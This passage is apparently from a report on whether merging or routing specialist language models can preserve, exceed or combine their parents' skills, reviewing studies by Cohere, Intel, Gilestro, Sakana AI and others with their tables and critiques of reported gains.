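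These results took Cohere considerable work. All six specialists started from the same instruction-following model, and each trained on a small amount of data from the other domains. The company tested merges with one specialist left out to find any that damaged the others, and found that even small differences in formatting could cause this damage. It then changed how it trained the specialists, and concluded that keeping them consistent mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

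Cohere merged the specialists using a weighted average, as more complex methods brought no significant improvement. Staff adjusted the proportions by hand through trial and error, raising the share of any specialist whose domain was doing badly. Each merge took little work, but checking it took a lot because the company was tracking about 500 measurements. At this model size, even large changes in the proportions usually moved a domain's score by only 2–3%.

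Some of the initial loss was temporary. After a few more training steps, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than in the main fine-tuning, many scores reached or exceeded the specialists' level. Cohere interprets this to mean that merging leaves abilities present but slightly out of line with one another, so small adjustments can restore them. Someone with suitable training data and a little more computation could therefore improve a model that scores poorly straight after merging.

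### Specialists that don't fit together

Developers who train each specialist purely for its own domain can get much worse results. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* trained specialists from a base model with four billion weights, using 10,000 examples for each domain. In merges of the mathematics and code specialists, mathematics scores fell steeply as the code specialist's share rose, and no proportion kept both skills in full. One reason is that the code specialist was poor at mathematics, scoring about 54 on a test where the mathematics specialist scored 84. But some merges scored below 50, worse than either specialist, so interference between the two probably lowered the scores further.

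The researchers could recover one skill by tuning the proportions of the merge. A merge of mathematics, code and instruction-following specialists, tuned by grid search, scored 83.1 on the same mathematics test. But such merges tended to improve in some domains and get worse in others.

A second experiment merged a specialist that gave short, direct answers with one that wrote out long reasoning first. A useful merge would do either on request, but the merged model answered in the style of whichever specialist had the larger share, regardless of the request. At one proportion, its answers became extremely long. Merging can evidently remove control over a model's behaviour even when the original specialists have the underlying abilities.

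Both problems eased when each specialist trained on 70% data from its own field and 30% from the other. The merged model then did well on mathematics and code across a wide range of merging proportions, and it gave short or long answers as requested. The full method repeatedly merges the specialists, trains new ones from the result and adjusts their data. Returning to a common model after each round limits how far the specialists can drift. The researchers conclude that whether models will merge depends on their training as well as the merging formula. They tested this only after supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether mixed data would be enough for specialists that have also had extensive reinforcement learning.

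*Altair-Nidhogg*, a November 2026 study by an Intel team, had even less success with standard recipes. It tested nine ways of moving or merging skills in Laya, a model with 421 million weights that picks one of several described options and can't write text. The study's four main specialists had learned to cope with misleading option names, sort requests sent to a human resources department, ignore instructions planted in the input, and handle inputs padded with irrelevant words.

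The team set its standard before reading the results. A recipe worked if the uncertainty range for the share of gain kept had a lower end of at least 80%, and the range for general accuracy excluded a loss of two points or more. It partly worked if the average share kept was at least 50% and it met the same limit on general accuracy. Of the nine recipes, none worked, six partly worked and three failed.

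| Method | Share of gain kept | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of two specialists | 75% | +1.2 points |
| Average of three | 61% | +1.7 points |
| Average of all four | 52% | +1.7 points |
| Sum of all four task vectors at full strength | 42% | −9.0 points |
| TIES at its usual setting | 64% | +1.5 points |
| Joint training, two runs | 116% and 120% | +0.9 and +0.3 points |

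The table shows both dilution and interference. Averaging more specialists gives each a smaller share, so each loses more of its skill. Adding the changes at full strength avoids dilution, but the specialists then damage one another and the model's general accuracy. Adding them at half strength worked better than either, keeping 75% of the specialists' skill, but the team chose that setting using the test questions, so the figure is optimistic. Most of the benefit of TIES came from resolving sign conflicts. That step alone kept 59%, while trimming small changes alone kept 31%. DARE didn't repair the damage from the full-strength sum.

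The results also depended on chance. Replacing one specialist with another trained the same way, but with different random choices, changed the share of skill kept by up to 8 points for the average and 23 for the full sum. The team estimated that only about 3% of a specialist's movement away from the plain model, measured by squared length, reflected what was distinctive about its training. The rest was random variation that any training run produces.

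These figures look far worse than Cohere's partly because they count only the specialist's gain over the plain model. On resisting planted instructions, for example, the plain model scored about 87%, the specialist 95.3%, and a model halfway between them 89.6%. The halfway model kept 33% of the gain but 94% of the specialist's score. The ratio of scores matters for judging danger because it compares the merged model's capability with the specialist's. The share of the gain measures how well merging transferred what the specialist had learned, and is the better guide for a skill that the plain model lacks altogether.

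Laya is a very small model, and the team tested it on synthetic data labelled by other AI models. The study shows that published recipes can fall well short when measured carefully, but it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

### When retention is high

| Condition | Higher retention | Lower retention | Can someone who finds the specialists online control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
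| Storage of the changes | Separate expert blocks | One averaged set of weights | Partly; BAR needs specialists in its own format |
| Training since the common base | Short fine-tuning | Long mid-training | Only by choosing other parents |
| Training data | Some general or cross-domain data | One domain only | Only by choosing other parents |
| Base model | Large and instruction-tuned | Small and raw | Only by choosing other parents |
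| Number of parents in an average | Two | Four or more | Yes |
| Work after merging | Tuned proportions and brief retraining | None | Yes, with test questions, data and some compute |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Yadav and colleagues systematically varied the base, the size and the number of parents, but used light training and easy tasks. The evidence that mid-training affects averages comes mainly from one stark comparison at seven billion weights. Support for mixed data comes from models of very different sizes, including Command A, but mixing isn't sufficient. Laya's specialists shared roughly four fifths of their training data with the plain model, and averaging four of them still lost about half of their gains.

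Only a specialist's developer can arrange some of the conditions for combining it well, so specialists released by strangers may not meet them. Morrison and colleagues found that specialists fine-tuned only on their own domain lost much of their general ability. The mathematics specialist's conversation score was 15.7 when it was trained without general data and 40.9 with it. Developers who want a strong general-purpose assistant have a reason to include general data anyway, but those who care about only one domain may not.

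Branch-Train-MiX can combine ordinary specialists while avoiding the worst losses from averaging. In Morrison and colleagues' comparison, it scored higher than BAR on mathematics (62.1) and tool use (47.9), but it scored only 32.1 on code, where BAR scored 49.9. The researchers' explanation is that specialists trained without constraints can become stronger individually but combine less well.

Keeping the experts separate also means the combined model takes more computation to run. When the researchers cut the number of active experts in BAR from four to three, its score fell from 55.1 to 19.5 on mathematics and from 48.5 to 16.5 on code. This left it worse at mathematics than the model they had started from. The specialist's weights were still in the model, but it could no longer use them well.

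## Does a combined model ever beat its strongest parent?

Combined models often beat all their parents on an average over several skills, but they seldom beat the best parent at a single hard skill. Researchers describe both results as outperforming every parent, but the higher average reflects broader coverage. Only beating the best parent at a single skill could take a combined model past a threshold for expert-level ability in one field when all its parents fall short.

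### Merging and routing on easy and hard tasks

Gilestro looked for both kinds of gain using specialists in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Each specialist was an adapter, a small set of weights added to an unchanged base model. Gilestro either merged the three adapters or routed each question to the right one. A program marked every answer right or wrong. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5 base models, and Gilestro repeated them with SmolLM2, an unrelated model from a different laboratory.

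| Base model and tasks | Best specialist | Merged model | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights, easy | 0.59 | 0.65 | Better than averaging |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights, easy | 0.81 | 0.87 | Equal to averaging |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights, easy | 0.61 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights, hard | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights, hard | Above 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

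Merging beat the best specialist only on the easy tasks, mainly by covering more kinds of task. Each specialist did badly outside its own field, and only the merged models were competent at all three kinds. With SmolLM2, the merged model scored 0.32 on its weakest kind of task, while the best specialist scored 0.13 on its weakest. The larger Qwen model could already do most of the easy tasks before any specialist training, so averaging could do little harm. Its averaged version answered every question correctly in two of the three categories.

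On the hard tasks, averaging did even worse with SmolLM2 than with Qwen, scoring below the best specialist in every training run. Routing beat averaging in every run with both models. But routing can't exceed the specialists' peak performance in this experiment, because every answer comes from one of them. Its score of 0.50 is the average of three specialists' scores in their own fields.

Gilestro trained each set of specialists only three or five times with different random choices, so small differences may be due to chance. With the smallest Qwen model, plain averaging beat the best specialist in four of five runs, which isn't statistically convincing, although TIES beat it more clearly. The tasks were also computer-generated puzzles, which are very different from professional work.

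### Dilution and headroom

Gilestro attributes the poor results on hard tasks to dilution, and compares it to an objection that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised against Darwin in 1867. Jenkin argued that if offspring were a blend of their parents, a rare useful trait would halve in strength at every cross and soon disappear.

A simplified model of training shows why extra parents don't help pass on a rare skill. Suppose one of four parents shows the skill in one of every 1,000 answers, and the other three never do. If a developer picks one parent at random and trains a new model on 100 of its answers, there is a one in four chance of picking the right parent and then a 9.5% chance that its answers include the skill, or about 2.4% overall. If the developer instead draws the 100 answers from an even mixture of all four parents, the skill appears in one of every 4,000 answers, and the chance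 of including it is about 2.5%.

Taking each skill from the parent strongest in it would help, but the developer would need a reliable way to identify that parent. Gilestro's proof covers training on parents' answers. It applies to averaged weights only by analogy, in that averaging dilutes a change found in only one parent by the same proportion.

Gilestro defines headroom as the score the specialists would reach if every question went to the right one, minus the averaged model's score. On the hard tasks, it was 0.09 for Qwen and 0.16 for SmolLM2. Because Gilestro's routing always picks the right specialist, headroom equals routing's lead over averaging and so can't explain that lead. Headroom was large when the base model was weak or the tasks were hard for it. In those cases, specialist training had added a lot that dilution could destroy. The same is likely to be true of a rare and difficult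 skill.

Searching for better merge proportions can recover some of the loss. Gilestro made many merges with random proportions, tested them on questions set aside for choosing among them, and kept the best one. In every run on hard tasks, the selected merge beat a merge with proportions fixed in advance, including one run in which the fixed merge failed badly.

The biggest gain over the parents came from small image classifiers. Gilestro trained two copies of a network on different classes of image until each had forgotten the other's classes and scored about 0.50 overall. The network made by averaging the two scored 0.955. This is a large gain in coverage, which the merged network could achieve without beating either parent on the classes that parent knew.

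Longer separate training didn't spoil the merge, even at 6.4 times the length of the original training. Language specialists with different tasks merged better after 12 passes through their data than after one, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.95. This conflicts with the evidence that long training makes merging harder, probably because Gilestro's small adapters and short training runs changed the models less than Morrison and colleagues' mid-training did.

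Merging models with conflicting conventions did cause failures. Gilestro trained two specialists to sort lists in opposite directions when a question didn't specify the order. Each parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25 by its own convention, but the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16.

### Merging again and again

People can merge models that are themselves merges, so losses or gains might build up. Gilestro followed three lines of models for six generations, all starting from the same base model with 1.5 billion weights. In each generation, every line learned one new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. The lines learned the same six skills in different orders and practised old skills alongside new ones. Gilestro compared several rules for when to merge:

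| Rule | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge with another line in every generation | 0.27 |
| Merge with the line's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge in the first two generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Train one model on all six skills in turn | 0.80 |

Merging helped at first. The lines that could refuse a merge led the lines that never merged by 0.68 to 0.60, since each could pick up skills that the others had learned. Later, the lines that had to merge every time collapsed. Gilestro suspected conflicting answer formats, because some skills called for "yes" or "no" and others for "1" or "2". But changing when the lines learned these formats didn't change when they collapsed. Adapters in later generations had been through more training and also held more skills, so the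 experiment can't separate the two effects.

No merging rule produced a better final model than ordinary training. Merging let the lines acquire skills sooner, up to the limit of what one adapter could hold. The collapse offers little protection against a careful person, who can test each merge and throw away the bad ones.

### Public models merged at random

Gilestro made all the specialists in these experiments. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) instead used 12 public models derived from each of four base models. Developers had built these public models for purposes including medicine, finance, home automation and judging offers on a television investment show. The researchers merged 15 random sets of each size from two to ten models, and then merged all 12. They scored every model on 16 benchmarks covering common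 sense, science, medicine and general knowledge.

Of the six merging methods, only task arithmetic clearly and consistently improved on the base models. Hitit and colleagues divided the summed changes by the number of parents and set λ to 1, so their version is plain averaging. With all 12 parents, it raised the average score by about one percentage point. TIES and a related method, Model Stock, each added about 0.1 points. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which rearrange the patterns found by singular value decomposition, lowered the score by 2.4 and 5.4 points. The sixth method, Subspace Boosting, is applied on top of other methods. Combined with task arithmetic, it gained about one point with 12 parents but lost 4.5 with two.

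The researchers' figures don't support their additional claim that task arithmetic beat the best individual model by roughly one to two points for three of the four base models.

| Base model | Base score | "Best" individual model | Merge of all 12 | Individual models that beat the "best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 50.3 | 50.4 | 51.2 | 2 of 12 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 56.9 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 2 of 12 |
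| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 55.3 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 9 of 12 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 58.8 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 8 of 12 |

The last column would contain only zeros if the comparison used the best individual models, but in all four cases the true best scores higher than the comparison assumes. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the supposed best ranks tenth out of 12 and scores below the base model, while three of the 12 score above the base model. The Qwen3 merges and the smaller Llama merge may or may not have beaten the true best. The larger Llama merge didn't, because at least three individual models scored higher than it did.

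The improvement over the base models doesn't depend on this comparison, and it still needs explaining, because only a quarter of the downloaded models individually beat the base model they came from. The researchers found that the models' task vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so averaging cancelled much of each change and left the merged weights close to the base. Averaging may have kept a small improvement common to many of the models while removing the damage that narrow training had done to each. That would produce a slightly better generalist with little of any specialist's rarest skill.

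In a smaller experiment with distinct specialists, Hitit and colleagues merged three medical models with three mathematical ones. The six-way merge did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models alone, which suggests that the two fields didn't interfere much. But comparing merges with each other can't show whether any of them beat its best parent.

### Small gains from close relatives

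Meta used merging to improve a phone-sized model with one billion weights. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens, then briefly trained it to handle longer texts. Meta then made several copies, trained each on a different domain, and combined them in a weighted average. To the researchers' surprise, the merged model did better than the individual specialists in most cases.

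Huber and colleagues found that this worked only when the model was already stable and the copies stayed close to it. Each copy trained on 60 million tokens in 500 small steps, whereas Morrison and colleagues' mid-training, which led to merging collapse, could use more than 800 times as many tokens. Meta's specialists were therefore slight variations on one model, and none had time to become much better than the others in its field. In these conditions, averaging can produce a model better than any of its parents because they have little specialist skill to dilute, but this also means they have little to pass on.

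### A claimed gain on graduate-level science

In May 2026, the company VIDRAFT reported in *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) that a merged model with 27 billion weights scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. One parent, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 85.5%. The other, an open model trained on reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 86.2%. Both parents were strong general reasoners with similar scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether merging can combine skills from different fields.

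The company found its recipe by an evolutionary search over 14 numbers that determine how much of each parent goes into different parts of the merged model. The search repeatedly mixes promising sets of numbers and randomly alters them. A diagnostic estimates which parts of each parent matter most for reasoning, and one of the 14 numbers sets the weight given to it. The best recipe gave more weight to the first parent's attention blocks and the second parent's feed-forward blocks.

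The merged model beats its better parent by 0.7 points, or about one and a half questions out of 198. Kim and colleagues ran the test 30 times and give an uncertainty of at most 0.4 points either way. That range covers the randomness in the model's answers, but not the chance that the parent would have outscored the merged model on a different set of science questions.

The selection procedure is a more serious problem. In the final stage, the researchers built a small number of promising merges, tested them on reasoning benchmarks and kept the best performer. They don't mention holding back separate questions for the final comparison. If GPQA Diamond was among the benchmarks used for selection, the winner's score is probably too high, because the highest of several scores tends to be partly luck. This could account for the entire 0.7-point lead.

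The controls suggest that any real gain is fragile:

| Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Better parent | 86.2% |
| Simple average of the parents | 86.1% |
| Search without the diagnostic | 84.4% |
| Diagnostic only | 85.6% |
| Fixed balance between the two | 86.0% |
| Full method | 86.9% |

Every version except the final one scored below the better parent. But the three partial versions were at a disadvantage because the researchers changed only the trust setting and left the other 13 settings at values chosen for the full method. A fairer test would repeat the whole search for each version.

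Results on eight other tests give the method some support. The merged model beat both parents on seven of them, usually by less than one point, but by 3.9 points on school science questions. It scored below the better parent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Consistent small gains are plausible for closely related models, as they were for Meta's model. VIDRAFT's larger merges scored 85.9% and 90.0% on GPQA Diamond, but Kim and colleagues give no scores for their parents, so these results don't show whether merging helped. The researchers acknowledge that merging can't supply a skill that both parents lack.

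### Six groups of specialists on hard tests

The best evidence on specialists with different strengths comes from Sun, Hou and colleagues' *ResMerge* (2026). They merged each of six groups of three public specialists, using three to eight methods per group. One method, their own, separates the largest pattern in each specialist's changes from the rest. It builds the merge mainly from the rest and adds the largest patterns back only as far as the specialists agree on them.

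The table compares the best specialist in each group with the best merge, both chosen separately for each test. LiveCodeBench is a set of fairly recent programming problems, and the researchers used it for only four groups. "Examples" means supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and "reinforcement" means reinforcement learning.

| Base model and specialist training | Overall: specialist / merge | GPQA Diamond: specialist / merge | LiveCodeBench: specialist / merge |
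|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement | 41.1 / 41.1 | 35.4 / 38.7 | 16.6 / 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, reinforcement | 52.5 / 53.7 | 30.1 / 27.6 | – |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement | 49.8 / 47.3 | 36.9 / 34.5 | 18.4 / 15.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reinforcement | 22.2 / 22.3 | 31.7 / 23.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, examples then reinforcement | 51.5 / 52.2 | 37.2 / 35.5 | 32.9 / 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, examples | 36.4 / 47.9 | 18.7 / 30.6 | 29.4 / 20.9 |

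On the overall average, the best merge beat the best specialist in five groups, though by about 0.1 points or less in two of them. It was ahead in only two of the six groups on GPQA Diamond and in none of the four on LiveCodeBench, even though the comparison favored merging, since there were usually more merges than specialists to choose the best from.

One of the two wins on GPQA Diamond, in the last group, is misleading because the best merge scored about the same as the base model its parents were trained from. The merge scored 30.6, the best specialist 18.7, and the base model 30.1. Narrow training had damaged the specialists' science ability, and most of the merge's gain over them came from restoring it.

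The last group also had the most sharply divided specialists, one each in mathematics, code and tool use. Task arithmetic gave the best overall result, and its scores show how the outcome depended on the difficulty of the test:

| Test | Best specialist | Task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, very hard competition mathematics | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025, very hard competition mathematics | 33.3 | 16.7 |
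| AMC 2023, easier competition mathematics | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500, mixed competition problems | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, harder programming | 29.4 | 20.9 |
| HumanEval+, short programs | 66.5 | 74.4 |

The merged model lost more than half of the mathematics specialist's score on AIME 2024, but it beat every specialist on MATH-500 and HumanEval+. The overall average rose from 36.4 to 47.9, which hides the loss on AIME. Someone who wanted the strongest possible mathematics model would be much better off with the original specialist.

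Some merges of specialists trained with reinforcement learning beat their parents on hard tests. In the first group, a TIES merge solved six of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, while no specialist solved more than three. It also scored 38.7 on GPQA Diamond, about seven more correct answers than the best specialist. But it scored zero on one test of tool use, where the best specialist scored 56. The specialists in this group had all trained on reasoning, two of them mainly on mathematics, so the changes from their training may have reinforced one another on these tests. If so, merging specialists in the same field is a more promising way to raise peak performance in that field than merging specialists in different fields. The evidence for this is weak, because the mathematics test has only 30 problems and there were several merges to choose from.

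### How the answer depends on the method

The claim that a weight merge rarely beats its strongest parent on hard tasks is well supported when one parent is far ahead of the others. Neither Gilestro nor Sun and colleagues found a merge that raised such a specialist's peak performance on a hard test. The claim is less secure when the parents are similar in strength, because merges do sometimes gain a few points. Searching over many merging recipes makes these gains easier to find, but it also makes lucky results easier to mistake for real improvements.

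Routing between intact models avoids dilution, so it can match the strongest parent on every skill if it picks the right model each time, but no single answer can be better than the chosen parent's. A mixture of experts is less constrained because several experts contribute to each token. BAR's mixture beat its mathematics specialist on school problems but fell short of it on competition problems, much like the merges in Sun and colleagues' last group.

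Training after the merge can also raise the peak, which may be why Cohere's finished model beat its code specialist at repairing real software.

The published experiments use fairly small models, and most of the hard tests have short answers that a program can check. Within those limits, a gain of a few points over the strongest parent matters mainly when that parent is just below a capability threshold. Anyone with access to that parent would have nearly all of the dangerous ability before combining any models.

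## Can a combined model do tasks that need several specialists' skills at once?

A combined model could complete tasks that none of its parents can, even without beating the best parent at any single skill, if every parent lacks one of the skills the task needs. In the earlier two-step example, a combination that kept both skills finished the task 64% of the time. That figure rests on the assumption that a model with two skills will use them together. People often can't do this. Someone who knows chemistry and speaks Korean may still struggle to explain a reaction in Korean.

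A model can combine skills in two ways. In sequential use, it finishes one step, writes down the result, and works from that in the next step. For example, a model merged from the science, software and planning specialists might draw up a plan, answer a laboratory question that the plan raises, and then write a program to process the results. In fused use, a single step needs two skills at once, such as writing a program that accounts for a particular instrument's errors. The model has no written intermediate result to link the two skills, so it has to combine them in the network's internal calculations.

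The difference can be very large. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 couples and a birthplace for one partner in each. They trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on who was married to whom and, separately, on where the spouse was born. For 450 of the couples, the training also included questions that needed both facts, with answers. For the other 243, they then named one partner and asked where that person's spouse was born. The models knew the individual facts and did well when they could reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

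A language model produces each token by passing numbers through its layers once, in order. To answer immediately, it has to find the spouse in an early layer and the birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored in too early a layer, that layer has already run by the time the model finds the spouse. Writing down the spouse's name solves this, because the name then goes through all the layers again. But the order of storage can't be the whole explanation, because immediate answers still failed when Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the upper ones.

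The models could answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document, and often if one came from the model's original training. As of late 2026, the strongest models can often link several real-world facts without writing out intermediate steps. Combining specialists from different developers is closer to the hard case, because no training document contains what both learned.

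### Early successes in Japanese mathematics and code

In the best-known success, Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, all made from the same base model (*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, 2024). They tested the result on 250 school mathematics problems in Japanese and counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

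| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model (Mistral 7B) | 2.0 |
| Japanese parent (Shisa Gamma) | 9.6 |
| Mathematics parent (WizardMath) | 18.4 |
| Mathematics parent (Abel) | 30.0 |
| Weight merge of all three parents | 52.0 |
| Layers of Abel and Shisa Gamma, stacked | 36.4 |
| Layers of the weight merge and Shisa Gamma, stacked | 55.2 |

Stacking keeps each layer's weights unchanged and searches for a good path through layers taken from two models. It produced a model with about 10 billion weights instead of 7 billion.

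These results required extensive searching. For the weight merge, a program tried 1,000 recipes and scored each on 1,069 other Japanese mathematics problems, which required more than a million answers. The search for a stacked model ran for 100 rounds of 128 candidates each. Without any search, TIES scored 4.4, DARE followed by TIES scored 35.2, and stacking scored zero. When stacking, the researchers tried the parents in every order and published the best scores, so the stacked results are probably somewhat inflated, but this doesn't affect the weight merge's score of 52.0.

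The 1,069 problems were valuable because they tested exactly the joint skill that the researchers wanted. The search made better use of them than training did. The best model that Akiba and colleagues got by training a parent on the same problems scored 43.2. Song and Zheng describe another search technique, Bayesian optimization, that finds competitive recipes with far fewer trials but still needs a way to score each candidate. A computer can mark school mathematics in seconds, but it would be impractical to run a long real-world project a thousand times to see which merge does best.

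The parents' low scores also make the merge seem to have added more than it did. WizardMath scored 83.2 on the English test these problems came from, so it could already do most of the mathematics. Akiba and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13-billion-weight models, where the parents scored 13.2 and 8.0 and the best merge 34.0. They then looked at problems that a stacked model solved and its mathematics parent didn't. In some cases, the parent had reasoned correctly but in English, so the stacked model only had to change the language of the answer. In others, the parent had misunderstood the Japanese or made a mistake in its reasoning. Only this second group shows a model combining the two skills to solve a problem.

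The Japanese parent is evidence against the rule that heavily trained specialists merge badly. It came from a model that had trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, twice the longest mid-training in Morrison and colleagues' experiment, where averaging led to collapse. The search still found a working merge by keeping more of that parent's changes than of the others'. A careful search may therefore make some merges work that would fail with standard settings.

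Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, tested a task that mixes skills more closely. They trained two adapters for a seven-billion-weight Llama model, one on mathematics and one on code. They then used GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 word problems with numbers too awkward for the model to calculate with reliably. The model had to write a short program for each problem, and a computer ran it to get the answer. Nearly every line of these programs requires both understanding the problem and writing correct code.

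| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.91% |
| Code adapter | 8.04% |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.18% |
| One adapter trained on both sets of data | 18.8% |
| Merged adapters | 21.11% |

The researchers merged the adapters using a form of task arithmetic with a separate multiplier for each adapter in every layer. They learned the multipliers in a brief extra round of training on a small sample of the original mathematics and code data. Unlike Sakana AI's search, this method needed no training problems that combined the skills, but the test prompts included eight worked examples of solving a problem with a program.

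Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have solved problems that neither adapter could. The mathematics adapter beat the base model by about 8 percentage points and the code adapter beat it by about 2, so together they should solve at most 16% of the problems, while the merged model solved 21%. This assumes that each adapter could still solve every problem the base model could. If that assumption is wrong, the two adapters could together have solved up to 22% of the problems, and the merged model might have solved nothing new. The merged model still did much better than either adapter, which is what matters to someone who wants the task done.

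Its lead over joint training is less impressive. The merged models answered with a program more than 99% of the time, while the jointly trained model sometimes failed to. Joint training also did better when the researchers combined three adapters trained on different prompt layouts, and they doubt that their method extends to many skills.

### Why specialists stop fitting together

Two other studies from 2024 reached more pessimistic conclusions. In *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024) trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on mathematics and another on code. At intervals during training, they combined the copies and measured the combined model's loss on program solutions to hard mathematics problems. The combined model improved at first, as each specialist learned something useful, but then got steadily worse, even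 though both specialists were still improving in their own fields.

Pari and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' internal representations, the patterns of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Both copies start with the same patterns, but training changes them differently in each copy. A combined layer blends the two copies' outputs, so the next layer receives a mixture that neither copy was trained to process. The researchers measured this drift by giving both specialists the same text and comparing which pieces of it each one represented as similar. The more these similarities differed between the specialists, the worse the late merges performed.

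Routers that chose a different blend for each token did better than a fixed blend, and letting them draw on neighbouring layers helped further. The gains then levelled off because layers far apart in the network represent text too differently to be interchangeable. Even the best combination had a loss of 1.17 on the joint task, compared with 1.04 for a base model trained directly on that task. Adding general text to the specialists' training didn't help. *Mixture-Trained Merging* later succeeded with specialists that each trained on data from the others' fields, so data from a partner's field may do more than general text to keep two models compatible.

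The study is weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 had 124 million weights and could hardly solve such problems, so the researchers measured how well it predicted the solutions. The models also forgot general skills and changed in other ways as their representations drifted, so the drift may not be the only cause. But the researchers' conclusion that specialists should exchange language instead of internal signals agrees with what Balesni and colleagues found inside a single model.

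In *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) tested whether merged models could handle new combinations of what the original models had learned separately. For images, they trained 24 models, each on one category of object in one visual style, such as sketches of fruit. They merged the models with eight different methods and tested the merged models on 120 new pairings of category and style, such as clip art of fruit. For language, they trained five models, each on a different task in a different language, and tested the merged models on pairings of task and language that none of the original models had been trained on.

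In image generation, many merges beat a jointly trained model. In the language test, most merges did worse on the new pairings than the base model had done before any specialist training. Tam and colleagues suggest that moving between languages is harder than moving between drawing styles. Sakana AI's result shows that merging across languages can work, but that merge used a parent trained broadly in Japanese and a search aimed at the joint task.

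The same study's results are a reason to be careful about judging a merged model's danger by how well it retains its parents' skills. In the language test, the merging methods that best preserved those skills tended to do worst on the new pairings. In the image tests, methods that did better on one tended to do better on both. Merging more parents lowered scores on the original tasks and raised them on new pairings, until both levelled off at around ten models. A merged model that scores poorly on its parents' tasks may therefore be better at combining their skills than those scores suggest.

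### Linking facts that separate specialists learned

More recently, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, directly tested whether a combined model can link skills. They trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where the spouses live. They then combined the adapters, either by averaging them or with a router that favours one or the other as the model works, and asked the combined model where a person's spouse lives. On six base models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights, the router-based combination was right between 1% and 9% of the time.

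This happened even though the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step and three of the six had been built to do so, so being able to write down intermediate results is evidently not enough. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified one-layer model, in which an adapter that stores a fact works like an entry in a lookup table. When the input resembles the question the adapter was trained on, the adapter pushes the output towards the stored answer. A question that mentions both marriage and residence partly resembles two entries. The summed adapters then push the output towards the spouse's name and towards a place at the same time, without using the name to look up the place.

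Training both adapters on worked examples almost removed the problem. The researchers added invented facts of both kinds, along with written solutions to questions that linked them. None of this material contained the answers to the test questions.

| Added to the adapters' training | Correct answers, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–9% |
| Linked questions with answers but no written reasoning | 1–12% |
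| Worked examples in the marriage adapter only | 9–13% |
| Worked examples in the residence adapter only | 11–35% |
| Worked examples in both adapters | 74–95% |
| Worked examples in both, linking other pairs of relations | 43–92% |

The last row matters most for models from unconnected developers. Specialists don't have to practise the exact task the merged model is later given, as long as both have practised the general pattern of working out one thing and using it to find the next. Ordinary reasoning models get a lot of this practice. The adapters in this experiment learned bare facts from short statements, so they may be much worse at joint tasks than a typical public specialist. Familiar subject matter also mattered, because the worked examples helped much less when the test facts were about invented people and places.

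Chen and colleagues also dispute how far the success of *LoRA Soups* extends, because GSM-Hard mostly changes the size of the numbers in familiar problems. They trained adapters on two easier levels of a mathematics test and combined them for a third level with longer problems. A seven-billion-weight mathematics model scored 68% on this third level without adapters and 34% with the two adapters averaged. The adapters had trained the model to reason in ordinary prose, which may have suppressed its tendency to solve problems with code. The drop is better evidence of conflicting styles than of a failure to combine two skills.

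In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could combine facts from different sources. They used a system that reads a passage and turns it directly into an adapter. They then asked two-step questions, with the necessary facts split between the base model's existing knowledge, the adapter and the prompt. The model had to give only the final answer.

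A model can get such questions right by a shortcut. If only one city appears in the material, a question about a city has only one plausible answer. The researchers therefore also built a stricter test, which added a second chain of facts with the same relations but different names, and asked about each chain in turn.

| Source of the facts, in order of use | Correct, one chain | Correct, two chains |
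|---|---|---|
| Base model, then prompt | 80% | 81–82% |
| Prompt, then base model | 83% | 63–64% |
| Base model, then adapter | 3% | About 1% |
| Adapter, then base model | 0.3% | 1–2% |
| Prompt, then adapter | 55% | 15% |
| Adapter, then prompt | 96% | 2% |

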